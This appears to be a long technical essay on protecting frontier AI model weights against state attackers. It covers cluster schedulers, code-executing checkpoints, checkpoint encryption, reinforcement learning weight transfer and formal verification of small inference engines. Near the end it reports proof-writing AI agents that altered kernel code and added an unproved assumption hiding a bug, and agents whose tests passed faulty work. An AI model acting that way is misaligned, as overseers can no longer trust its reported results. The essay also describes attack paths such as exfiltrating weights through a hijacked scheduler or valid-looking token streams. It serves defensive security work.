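| Recovery from a healthy group | Web server and client on training machines | Encrypted in transit |

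Conversion and evaluation are easy to forget because they don't slow the run down. But evaluation changes often, as researchers think of new things to test, and dozens of different jobs may read a model's checkpoints during training.

### What the schedulers do

Slurm comes from supercomputing. According to SchedMD, which develops it, Slurm gives users access to machines for a period of time, starts and monitors their jobs, and manages a queue of waiting work. A central controller assigns the work, and a background program on each machine, normally running with full privileges, runs it. NVIDIA's *Slurm* page says that more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, and that SchedMD is now part of NVIDIA.

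Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are packages containing a program's files and libraries, and replaces any container that fails. It suits web services better than long training runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, notes that such systems are designed for short-lived programs with no state to lose, whereas a training job has to resume from a particular checkpoint. The cluster's operators therefore use an extra layer that tracks a job's progress.

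Ray distributes Python functions across many machines. Developers often use it for reinforcement learning, in which some machines generate text while others train the model. *Ray* (2017) explains that when a programmer defines a remote function, the system automatically sends it to every worker.

| Scheduler | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm 25.11.2 | 551,323 lines of C | Debian's automatic count |
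| Kubernetes, 2024 | About 2.2 million lines of Go | A contributor's figure |
| Ray, 2017 | About 40,000 lines | The original paper |

The first figure is from Debian's page for the package. The second is from an interview published by Kubernetes (2024) and may include tests. The interview also mentions a little over 240 outside dependencies. Ray must be far larger now, because Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 5,151 commits to it by 417 people in the year to April 2026.

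A scheduler can start any program on any machine, which makes it as sensitive as the weights, even though it doesn't need to read them. An attacker who controls Slurm's controller can start a job in the training team's name and have it read the checkpoint folder. With full privileges, the job can read the training program's memory instead. Neither method requires a flaw in PyTorch, NCCL or the GPU driver.

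Allowing only signed programs to run would stop the crudest version of this attack. It protects Ray less, because Ray receives functions while it is running, so the lab signs a program whose purpose is to run whatever code it receives. Just-in-time compilers cause much the same problem.

### Attacks and flaws

Criminals have already used Ray this way. Its developers designed it for trusted networks and left out any check on who submits a job. BeyondMachines reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet during a campaign in late 2025, up from a few thousand during an earlier one. Presumably far fewer were hijacked. The attackers mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but they also stole data and passwords. According to Oligo, they used Ray's own job-distribution features to spread from cluster to cluster.

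In August 2026 the American cyber-defence agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different Ray flaw, which could let them run code on a vulnerable server. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes the deadline for federal agencies as one of the tightest CISA sets. A frontier lab is unlikely to leave Ray open to the internet, but an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop may be on the same trusted network as Ray.

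Slurm verifies who sent each request, and most clusters use a separate program called MUNGE to do this. In February 2026, MUNGE's developers announced a flaw that had been present since version 0.5. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing for research, explained that a user on the machine could make MUNGE leak its secret key and then impersonate anyone, including the administrator. SchedMD told sites to treat the flaw as if it gave any local user full control.

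Slurm has a built-in alternative to MUNGE, but SchedMD warned against switching in a hurry because a site can't safely change its authentication method while jobs are running. A lab halfway through a three-month training run would have to interrupt the run or wait for it to finish.

Ubuntu's *USN-8197-1* (2026) describes a flaw in Slurm that might have let an ordinary user run code as administrator. SchedMD's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available (CVE-2026-65107 et seq)* lists fixes for several more, including one that let a junior operator alter administrators' accounts. An automated scan of Slurm in September 2025, which Open Hub reproduces, had 255 possible defects still outstanding. Many are probably harmless, but a reviewer would have to check each one to find out.

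### Checkpoints that can run code

PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format uses pickle, the Python format that also caused trouble in serving engines. An attacker who can alter a pickled checkpoint can hide a program in it, and every machine that loads the file may run that program. In a full restart, it could run on thousands of training machines at once, all of which hold weights.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only a limited set of data types. Plain formats restrict the contents further. A file in safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, consists of a short header followed by raw numbers. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights. The loading code needs to check that the positions lie inside the file and that the sizes match, which takes perhaps a few hundred lines, including the header parser.

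Training loses very little by using a plain checkpoint format. Tables of weights are already sequences of bytes in memory, so they need no serialization, as *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* notes. The remaining state is small. It includes the seeds of the random number generators, which *MoFa* (2025) lists, and the training program's place in the data. A few lines of plain text can hold both.

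However, a plain format doesn't stop an attacker from changing the weights, so the loading program also has to check a signature to confirm that the training machines wrote the checkpoint.

### One job on its own machines

Slurm and Kubernetes mostly share machines among many users and kinds of job. A lab could give its most important run a dedicated cluster, where no sharing would be needed.

Some smaller teams have restarted interrupted runs by hand. The LLM360 K2 run used 60 machines with eight GPUs each, plus four spares. When a machine failed, which happened almost every week, engineers swapped in a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European language models, describes submitting a new job by hand after each interruption, and notes that Slurm can queue a follow-up job to start automatically. The automation for a single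 run is mostly a loop that detects a failure, picks a spare and restarts the program.

At Meta's scale, keeping spare machines ready also saves time. When a run on Meta's cluster returned all its GPUs to the company's general system and asked for new ones, getting them could take five minutes. Spares removed most of that delay. A cluster of 12,500 servers with a failure every 18 minutes has 80 failures a day. If each failure takes a server away for a week, an invented figure that is probably too pessimistic, the lab needs about 560 spares, or 4.5% of the cluster.

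The program on each training machine could then accept only three commands: start the signed training program, stop it, and report on its health. Someone who took over the controller could halt the run but couldn't start a program that copies the weights. As a rough estimate, the controller and these small programs would take 1,000 to 3,000 lines of code, less than 1% of Slurm's size.

Teams replace general schedulers when they have to. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on a video-generation system, describes a data-processing cluster that outgrew Ray at more than 2,000 machines. Ray's central coordinator was using over 100 GB of memory, and its crashes took down the whole coordination layer. The team tried several adjustments, then wrote a replacement. The cluster wasn't used to train a model, and nothing suggests the replacement was especially small, but the example suggests that writing a purpose-built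 scheduler is ordinary engineering.

Finding subtle hardware faults is harder to fit into three commands. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines in investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. To find a fault like that, someone has to examine the weights, with tools they may have to write during the investigation.

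Part of this work can be done without plaintext. Meta also runs the same training steps repeatedly, with all randomness removed, and compares the resulting checkpoints to find machines that calculate differently. Comparing the checkpoints' hashes would work as well. For the rest, a lab would have to let a few people open supervised sessions on machines that hold the weights, or accept that some faults will take longer to find.

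### Encrypting before the data leaves

A dedicated cluster still needs storage, and the software for large distributed storage systems can easily run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Encryption can take nearly all of it out of the trusted code base. Each training machine encrypts its part of the checkpoint in main memory, so all the software that handles the checkpoint afterward sees only encrypted data. The file-system client is a partial exception, because it often runs inside the operating system, where it could still read the training program's memory.

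Encrypting checkpoints takes little processor time. Suppose the model's state is spread over a group of 800 servers, and about 15 other groups hold identical copies. Only one group has to save, so each of its servers encrypts about 19 GB. At 3 GB per second, which a single modern processor core can roughly manage, this takes about six seconds every 33 minutes, and training continues meanwhile. Any compression has to happen before encryption, because encrypted data doesn't compress. *BitSnap* reports shrinking the weights sixteenfold by storing mainly the differences between checkpoints, but a lab that wanted those savings would have to run the compression code on the training machines.

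Storage probably has spare capacity, too. *From Detection to Recovery* found that checkpoint saves averaged 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed, while requests piled up in the network file system. This suggests that the disks weren't the bottleneck, and that a simpler program writing large blocks in order might even be faster.

The lab also has to decide who can decrypt checkpoints. A training machine could encrypt each checkpoint with a public key, so it could write checkpoints but not read old ones. Reading would require the matching private key, which the lab's key management system would use only for a machine that proves it is running approved software. In Meta's design the training machines rarely read from storage, so a request for a full checkpoint would be unusual enough to justify requiring two people's approval. Evaluation jobs read far more often, so the lab would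 have to give them a small, fixed inference engine and let researchers change only the questions and the scoring, which can run on a machine without weights.

Encryption also protects checkpoints on broken drives. A firmware bug left some of the SSDs in Meta's job readable but not writable. Nobody can wipe such a drive, so an unencrypted checkpoint would stay readable until someone destroyed the drive.

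### What serving can leave out

An inference server loads the weights once, from a file that the lab can encrypt and sign beforehand. Every server loads the same file, which at four bits per weight is a thirtieth the size of a training checkpoint. Serving involves no optimizer state, conversion or evaluation.

Failures also matter much less in serving. If one server breaks, its users lose the answers in progress and their KV caches, but the other servers keep running. The servers don't have to agree on which step the model has reached, and none has to send its copy of the model to another. Many companies use Kubernetes for serving because it makes it easy to add servers when demand rises and to roll out new versions. But a machine that only ever runs one inference engine can start it at boot, so it doesn't need a program that accepts jobs from a scheduler.

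## Whether serving can be separated from training

Hardening only the servers does not protect the weights in the training cluster. The weights exist there first, often months before customers use them, and the software around them is much larger than the software on the servers. A thief needs only one copy, so one who can reach both systems will choose the training cluster if it is easier to break into.

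A lab can close its training cluster to outsiders, while a public server has to accept text from strangers. Closing the cluster rules out attacks that start with a malformed request, but a state can also attack through an employee's laptop or a supplier. The cluster has far fewer users than the server, but each of them can do more. A researcher can run new code next to the weights, while a customer can only send the model text, so a researcher's stolen account may be more useful to an attacker than a million customer accounts.

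Another reply is that the model is unfinished much of the time. Weights from the first week of a run are nearly worthless, but they become valuable long before the lab has finished. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the computing used to build Olmo 3, an open family of models. The final run for the larger base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours, and turning it into a reasoning model took another 97,000. Someone who stole the base model would have avoided 92% of the combined GPU-hours. The thief would still need to know how to do the rest. The saving would also be smaller at a lab that uses a larger share of its computing on the later stages.

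### Reinforcement learning needs both

In most of those later stages, the model learns from its own answers. A typical step of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. An inference engine writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The trainer changes the weights to make the better answers more likely.
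4. The trainer's machines send the new weights to the inference engines, which start the next batch.

A common method called GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the other rewards for the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

If only one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

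Writing the answers takes most of the time in a reinforcement learning step. *Seer* (2025) reports 63 to 87% in three production workloads. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for one task, with 7% for scoring and 22% for training. But *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found 49% in measurements with shorter answers.

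Reinforcement learning is still the smaller part of training, at least in open research. It took 17% of the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for Olmo 3, including failed runs and experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights, though these models are all tiny by current standards. Leading labs may devote a larger share to it, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe them as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning.

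### Seconds to copy a model

The new weights have to reach the inference engines quickly. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 seconds to copy 1.6 TB of weights from 64 training GPUs to 32 inference GPUs, compared with 86.1 seconds using NCCL. The company's RL steps take less than five minutes for a model of this kind. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, vLLM (2026) reports 7.5 seconds, and LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports 7.2, down from 53. Moonshot's tool takes about 20 seconds to update thousands of GPUs, according to *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026).

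These speeds make it impossible to put a strict outgoing limit between the trainer and the inference engines. At 1 Mb/s, a single 1.6 TB update would take 148 days. Sending only the changes would be faster, but still too slow. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk whose speaker hypothesized that fewer than 1% of the weights, in the form the engine uses, change between versions. For a 500 GB model, that would be about 5 GB, which would take 11 hours to send. Small updates would also make it easier for a thief who had already copied the whole model to keep the copy current.

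The trainer and the engines therefore have to be behind the same barrier, and transferring weights between them creates new ways to reach the weights. In Prime Intellect's system, inference machines use RDMA to read directly from the training GPUs' memory, so the trainer has to give them keys for reading the weights. LMSYS's method keeps an extra 32 GB copy of an inference engine's weights in main memory for each training process.

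### What a small engine could do in such a run

The engine that writes the answers could be small and fixed. Morrison and colleagues call writing them "functionally identical" to large-scale serving, but it's easier in one respect. The trainer supplies the problems in batches, so the engine needs no public web server and doesn't have to show answers as the model writes them. Nano-vLLM already works roughly this way. The engine would also have to accept new weights and report the probability of each token it chose.

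Those probabilities have to match the trainer's. Gholipour and colleagues point out that two engines can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, which distorts training. A lab could remove one cause of this by using the same small forward pass for both serving and training.

| Part of the run | Access to the model's weights | Could its code be small and fixed? |
|---|---|---|
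| Writing answers | Reads them | Yes |
| Scoring with tests | None | It can run on another machine |
| Scoring with a second model | None, only the second model's | Yes, with another copy of the engine |
| Updating the weights | Rewrites them | Only if researchers stop changing the method |
| Copying the weights | Reads them | Yes, if both weight formats stay fixed |

The last row takes more code than it seems to. vLLM packs, rearranges and sometimes quantizes weights to suit its GPU kernels, so a table of weights in the trainer has no single matching place in the engine. To avoid writing a separate translation for every model and kernel, Prime Intellect runs vLLM's loader once on placeholders, records every operation, and repeats the necessary ones at each update. A lab with one model and one engine could write its one translation by hand.

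Scoring may need its own machines inside the barrier. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. At 18 bits per token, a batch of 1,000 such answers would take three minutes to send out at 1 Mb/s, which is most of a five-minute step. But the scoring program may have to run code that the model wrote, so the lab should keep it off the machines that hold weights.

Freezing the engine would limit some research. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare for making this process more efficient, 22 change only which problems or answers the trainer uses, so they could work without changing the engine. Another 13 use speculative decoding, which changes the engine. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing the weights while the engine is generating answers and keeping the old KV cache. This increased output up to fourfold without hurting accuracy, but a lab would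 have to build it into the engine before the review.

A small serving engine also doesn't shrink the software on the machines that run the trainer. In the tests by vLLM and Prime Intellect, two thirds of the machines were trainers, though other runs may divide them differently. Some systems serve and train on the same GPUs. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes systems that finish writing answers and then rearrange the weights for training. LMSYS (2026) trained an adapter for Kimi K3 with both jobs sharing GPUs. In those designs, the large training program can access the same memory as the small engine.

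Public serving can become part of training too. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its model, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates and tests the weights, in a cycle of about five hours. A hardened server could handle this, because new weights don't require new code. But the training cluster always needs the latest weights, and it now trains on data from users' behaviour, so it is no longer fully closed to outsiders.

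### Other work that needs the weights

Experiments take up most of a lab's computing. They accounted for 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, and Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs take only 10 to 23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies. Many experiments use small or short-lived models that are not worth stealing. The security problem comes from experiments that use the best model, and a hardened server could run some of those.

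Evaluation is the easiest case, because most tests need only the model's answers and perhaps some token probabilities. Researchers can change the questions and the scoring without changing the server. But a test of what the model could do after further training needs the same access as fine-tuning.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also work from the larger model's answers alone. Outsiders can use it too, which is why Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the things a lab has to protect. A server that gives researchers plenty of text and token probabilities should give customers less of both.

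Fine-tuning needs a backward pass, so an ordinary text interface isn't enough. A lab could offer a fixed program that accepts examples and trains an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table W, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W is 7,168 × 7,168 and the narrow side is 16, the adapter has about 229,000 weights, less than half a percent of W's 51 million. The program only reads the original weights and can keep the adapter on the server. This would suit routine customization, but a researcher inventing a new training method would need to change the program.

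Interpretability is the hardest to move behind an interface. For Kimi K3, recording one list of 7,168 numbers after each of the 93 layers produces 1.3 MB per token, which would take more than ten seconds to send at 1 Mb/s, so the analysis has to run near the weights. A server could offer fixed operations, such as recording one layer or adding a chosen list of numbers to it, but the records reveal something about the weights. Researchers also have to write new code to try a new idea. They could develop it on an open model and submit it for review when it works, but this would be slow if the effect they were studying appeared only in the best model.

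### The most valuable model may have no public users

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for labs approaching fully automated AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using a model in its own research than from serving it to customers, though they give no figures. If they're right, hardening public servers first would protect the models served to customers before the more valuable ones used for research.

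Hardening inference would still make sense, because a model doing research inside the lab also generates tokens. Internal servers are easier to harden than public ones, since a lab can refuse features that customers would demand. They may also need to send out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the best model could write only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the Weight Enclave would carry out.

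But automated research would also make the training side harder to protect. Much of the model's output would be new training code, and the lab would want to try it on its next model quickly. A team that can barely review its human researchers' changes would also have to review changes from thousands of AI researchers, or leave the review to AI models.

### Sealing a finished model

A lab could separate serving from training once a model is finished, even if it can't do so during training. It would encrypt the weights with a key that only its approved inference engine can obtain, check that the engine gives the right answers, and destroy every other copy. If the lab had encrypted its checkpoints, it could destroy their keys instead of wiping thousands of drives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested the core of this plan, which is to destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted copy exists.

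The lab would first have to find all the copies, including converted files, evaluation servers and weights left in main memory. This would be easier if every program had to request access from the key management system from the start, because the system's records would then show where to look.

If a model were completely sealed, nobody could continue training it, fine-tune it by a new method or investigate any strange behaviour with new tools. Labs that expect to gain a lot from further reinforcement learning are unlikely to accept this for their best model, but they might accept it for an older one that they only want to serve.

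A more practical version would keep a second encrypted copy, which several people together could open for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are worth stealing during the last 30 days of training and the following year of service. Without sealing, they are exposed on the training side for 395 days. If the lab seals them after training and reopens them for one week every quarter, the exposure falls by 85%, to 58 days. The risk would probably fall by less, because an intruder already in the cluster could wait for the next opening and copy the weights to another machine there within seconds. The lab could reduce this risk by reinstalling the machines from signed software before each opening, though that wouldn't remove an intruder hidden in the firmware.

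The lab could also freeze the whole training program and its kernels for its most valuable reinforcement learning run, and let researchers experiment on less valuable models elsewhere. The frozen program would be bigger than a serving engine, but reviewers would only have to check it once per run.

Labs already have much of the evidence needed to tell whether this is workable. They could publish how many people and programs read a finished model's weights in the months after its release, and how often an interface would have been enough. If nearly all of the reads were for evaluation and generating text, sealing the weights would disrupt little work. But if researchers needed new fine-tuning or interpretability code every day, the lab would soon have to unseal them.

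A lab could also complete a large reinforcement learning run with a frozen engine, and report the slowdown and every change its engineers wanted to make. It could test the weakest-place argument directly by giving two equally skilled teams the same budget and time, and having one try to steal the weights through serving and the other through training.

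## Whether fewer lines stop a state attacker

Less code contains fewer flaws on average, which is the case for a small stack. But the benefit of removing code is much smaller than the reduction in lines until the remaining code is short enough to check in full.

### Six flaws or 1,800

Programmers often measure code quality by defect density, the number of defects per 1,000 lines. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) gives a density of 0.59 for open-source C and C++ projects that used Coverity, an automated scanner, and calls 1.0 the accepted standard for good software. TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects* gives 0.72 for 684 million lines of proprietary code. These figures are old and count only the defects the scanner detected, many of which were probably harmless.

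A recent count found security flaws at about the same rate. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes AI agents that search the Linux kernel for flaws, write attacks to confirm them and draft patches. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), the agents found 1,724 flaws in 2.8 million lines, or 0.62 per 1,000. They had chosen those lines as the most promising 7% of the kernel to search, so the rest may have fewer flaws per line.

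At 0.6 flaws per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has six flaws and a 3-million-line program has 1,800. An attacker can't reach or use most of them. If an attacker can reach and use one flaw in 20, a number invented for illustration, the chance that at least one of n flaws works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column assumes reviewers have found and fixed 90% of the flaws.

| Lines | Flaws | Chance that at least one works | Chance after review |
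|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 1,800 | Almost 100% | 99.99% |
| 300,000 | 180 | 99.99% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 26% | 3% |

Deleting nine tenths of the largest program barely hinders a state attacker, who needs only one flaw and still has many to choose from. Review likewise barely helps with 3 million lines, but it makes the smallest program much safer. Reviewers are also far more likely to catch 90% of the flaws in 10,000 lines than in 3 million.

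Separate barriers also work better when each is small. If an attacker needs one flaw in the request handler and another in the engine, and each has 10,000 unreviewed lines, the chance of success is 7%, compared with 26% with only one of these barriers. With 300,000 lines in each, the chance stays above 99.9% even with both barriers.

OpenAI's results include something close to a direct test of whether less code stops attackers. On typical Linux systems, 948 of the flaws let an ordinary user take full control. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the attacks worked on the hardened, cut-down system that Google uses for a hacking contest. Some of that 98% drop came from extra protections rather than from less exposed code, and an attacker needs only one of the remaining 21 attacks to take control.

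### The seL4 benchmark

The best-known example of checking everything is seL4. It is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that does only a few essential jobs, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory, and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof about the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

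They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed one that includes its data structures, and the C code. They then proved that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. Most of the work in the first proof went into invariants, which are facts that must remain true after every operation. For example, a reference to an object must always lead to an object of the right type.

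The proof covers every possible input, including malicious ones, so it rules out crashes, endless loops and buffer overflows in the C code. It assumes that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware itself work correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs about the compiled program and the flow of information between programs. According to microkerneldude, a blog by an seL4 researcher, the proof about the compiled program means that a buggy or compromised compiler is no longer a risk.

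The assumption about hardware would be harder to accept on an inference server, because a GPU's "hardware" includes tens of megabytes of closed firmware. A state that couldn't break into a proven engine would probably attack the firmware next.

The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and research. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need six person-years. Adding a simple system call to seL4 took a day, plus up to a week to update the proof. Re-verifying one large set of features took 1.5 to 2 person-years.

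A minimal inference engine is about the right size for a proof like seL4's. The needed and useful parts of a serving engine come to an estimated 2,000 to 15,000 lines, between a quarter and nearly twice the size of seL4's C code. Much of the engine's arithmetic is also simpler than a kernel's memory management. But the original seL4 proof covered a single processor core with interrupts mostly off, while a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. The line estimates also include Python that calls PyTorch, so a proof would have to cover Python and PyTorch too. A lab would do better to write the engine in a language like Rust.

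### What a lab would want to prove

The most basic property is memory safety, which means no request can make the engine read or write memory it shouldn't. The lab would also want to prove that nothing leaves the engine except tokens.

It isn't enough to prove that every output is a valid token number, because a sequence of valid tokens can encode the weights, as in the example of the infected compiler. The theorem has to say which token comes out:

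token = Sample(Forward(weights, text so far), random seed)

Here Forward is a plain reference version of the model, perhaps as short as the 185 lines in run.c, and Sample is the rule for choosing a token. If the engine sends only tokens that satisfy this equation, it can't hide stolen weights in them. Genuine answers still reveal a little about the model, and someone who already controls other software on the machine might send signals through the timing of the answers.

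The lab doesn't have to prove that the answers are true, helpful or harmless, and nobody knows how to write a specification for that. An engine that correctly runs a badly trained model gives bad answers without leaking anything. The lab also doesn't have to prove that every request gets an answer, because an engine that stops working inconveniences customers without leaking the weights.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) present a partial solution. They built an engine and proved that it always produces exactly the same scores for the same prompt, however it batches requests, splits up prompts or reuses its KV cache. Their central invariant is that every reusable cache entry equals the value the engine would get by recalculating it from scratch. This rules out bugs like the one in a production engine that gave a request another request's out-of-date cache entries.

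The engine has 14,043 lines of code, plus 3,028 for GPU kernels. On an H200, it generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the vLLM modes designed for the same purpose, but more slowly than vLLM's and SGLang's normal modes. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't serve Kimi K3. Users also have to trust the Triton compiler and the connection between the proofs about the engine and those about its kernels.

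The theorem guarantees that the scores are consistent, but not that they are correct. Qin and colleagues point out an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it. So would an engine with a backdoor that answered a secret prompt with the same piece of the weights every time. Checking each kernel against a plain reference version, as Volta does, would close part of this gap.

### Proofs written by AI

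*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand. That need is quickly shrinking. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

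In some ways the result goes further than the original seL4 proof. It covers several processor cores running at once, the start-up code, and every machine instruction in the finished program, so users don't have to trust the compiler. But it doesn't prove that one program can't leak data to another, a guarantee closer to what a defender of model weights needs.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Must users trust the compiler? |
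|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | Yes, until a later proof |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | No |
| Vosti, 2026 | 17,071 | 65,000, for the engine only | Yes |

A small program checks the 1.6 million lines of proof, but people still have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. For xv6's main theorem, these come to 4,627 lines, not many fewer than the kernel has, and that excludes the official model of the processor.

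AI also makes verified software less work to change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6 26 times during the project, and agents could repair the proofs within several hours of each change. If this works for inference engines, a lab wouldn't have to leave a verified engine unchanged for years.

The agents were much better at finishing proofs than at deciding what to prove. One got stuck on a function with a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the problem. The researchers also found that their theorem about recovering from crashes assumed a brand-new disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded this in its notes, but nobody had read that part.

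*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust for verified checking programs. The agents' own tests passed work that later turned out to be faulty. One verified checker could still print the wrong verdict because of a mistake where its output left the verified code. An engine could have the same weakness where it outputs tokens. The paper concludes that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence.

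GPU kernels are still difficult to verify. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with proofs of equivalence for all 30 test problems, but the proofs covered simplified versions without parallel threads. Neither of the models compared could prove thread safety for every problem.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports about $140 in AI costs for roughly 2,000 lines of proof, or seven cents a line. At that price, a proof as long as seL4's would cost $14,000. Proofs about operating systems are probably harder and need more attempts, but even a hundred times as much, $1.4 million, would be a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

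### Cheaper flaws for both sides

AI has helped attackers at least as much. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts OpenAI's cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, while OpenNET reports that hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable attack. An operation with a billion dollars could pay for more than 800 searches like OpenAI's. Labs outside the United States also have suitable models. *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

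Defenders can run the same searches, but they then have to fix what they find. The number of security flaws fixed in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who say they are "completely overwhelmed". A small engine would be much easier to search and fix. OpenAI's search cost about 43 cents per line, so searching 10,000 lines would cost about $4,300, and a few engineers could fix six flaws in a week.

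A search that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't show that none exist, because OpenAI also found that stronger models find more of them. An attacker with next year's model may find vulnerabilities that this year's model missed. The lab therefore has to repeat the search with each new model, and hope to get access to it before attackers do. A proof remains valid as models improve, as long as its assumptions hold.

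### The case for code that everyone uses

A lab that writes its own engine loses the benefit of years of testing by other people. When one company reports a bug in vLLM, every other user can get the fix, but a private engine has only one user to find its bugs.

The history of seL4 shows how many defects new code can have. Before the second step of the proof, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144, bringing the total to 18 per 1,000 lines, about 30 times Coverity's rate for open-source projects. The comparison is rough, because a proof catches mistakes that a scanner doesn't, but at those rates a new 10,000-line engine would have as many defects as 300,000 lines of established code, which is about the size of SGLang.

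Testing in only one environment also hides mistakes. The developers of the xv6 kernel had tested it only on an emulator, which turned on a memory-management feature that the processor's specification leaves off by default. The start-up code never turned the feature on, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

Purpose-built code can also repeat old mistakes. Llama2.c has a classic buffer overflow, and nano-vLLM still uses pickle. AI models are trained on a great deal of code with such errors, so engines written with their help, like ds4, may contain similar ones.

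But serious flaws also survive for a long time in popular code. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes another, which Nicholas Carlini found in the Linux kernel. Ordinary use rarely tests the unusual input an attacker would send. In seL4, use had uncovered only a tenth of the defects in the C code.

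A lab can make up for much of the experience that a new engine lacks. It can turn every published flaw in vLLM, SGLang and Triton into a test for its own engine, keep established code for jobs such as encryption, and publish the engine's source so that outsiders can search it for flaws, since only the weights have to stay secret. A lab that is unwilling to do this and to pay for the searches and proofs would probably be safer with a trimmed version of vLLM than with 10,000 new lines of code that nobody else has tried to break.
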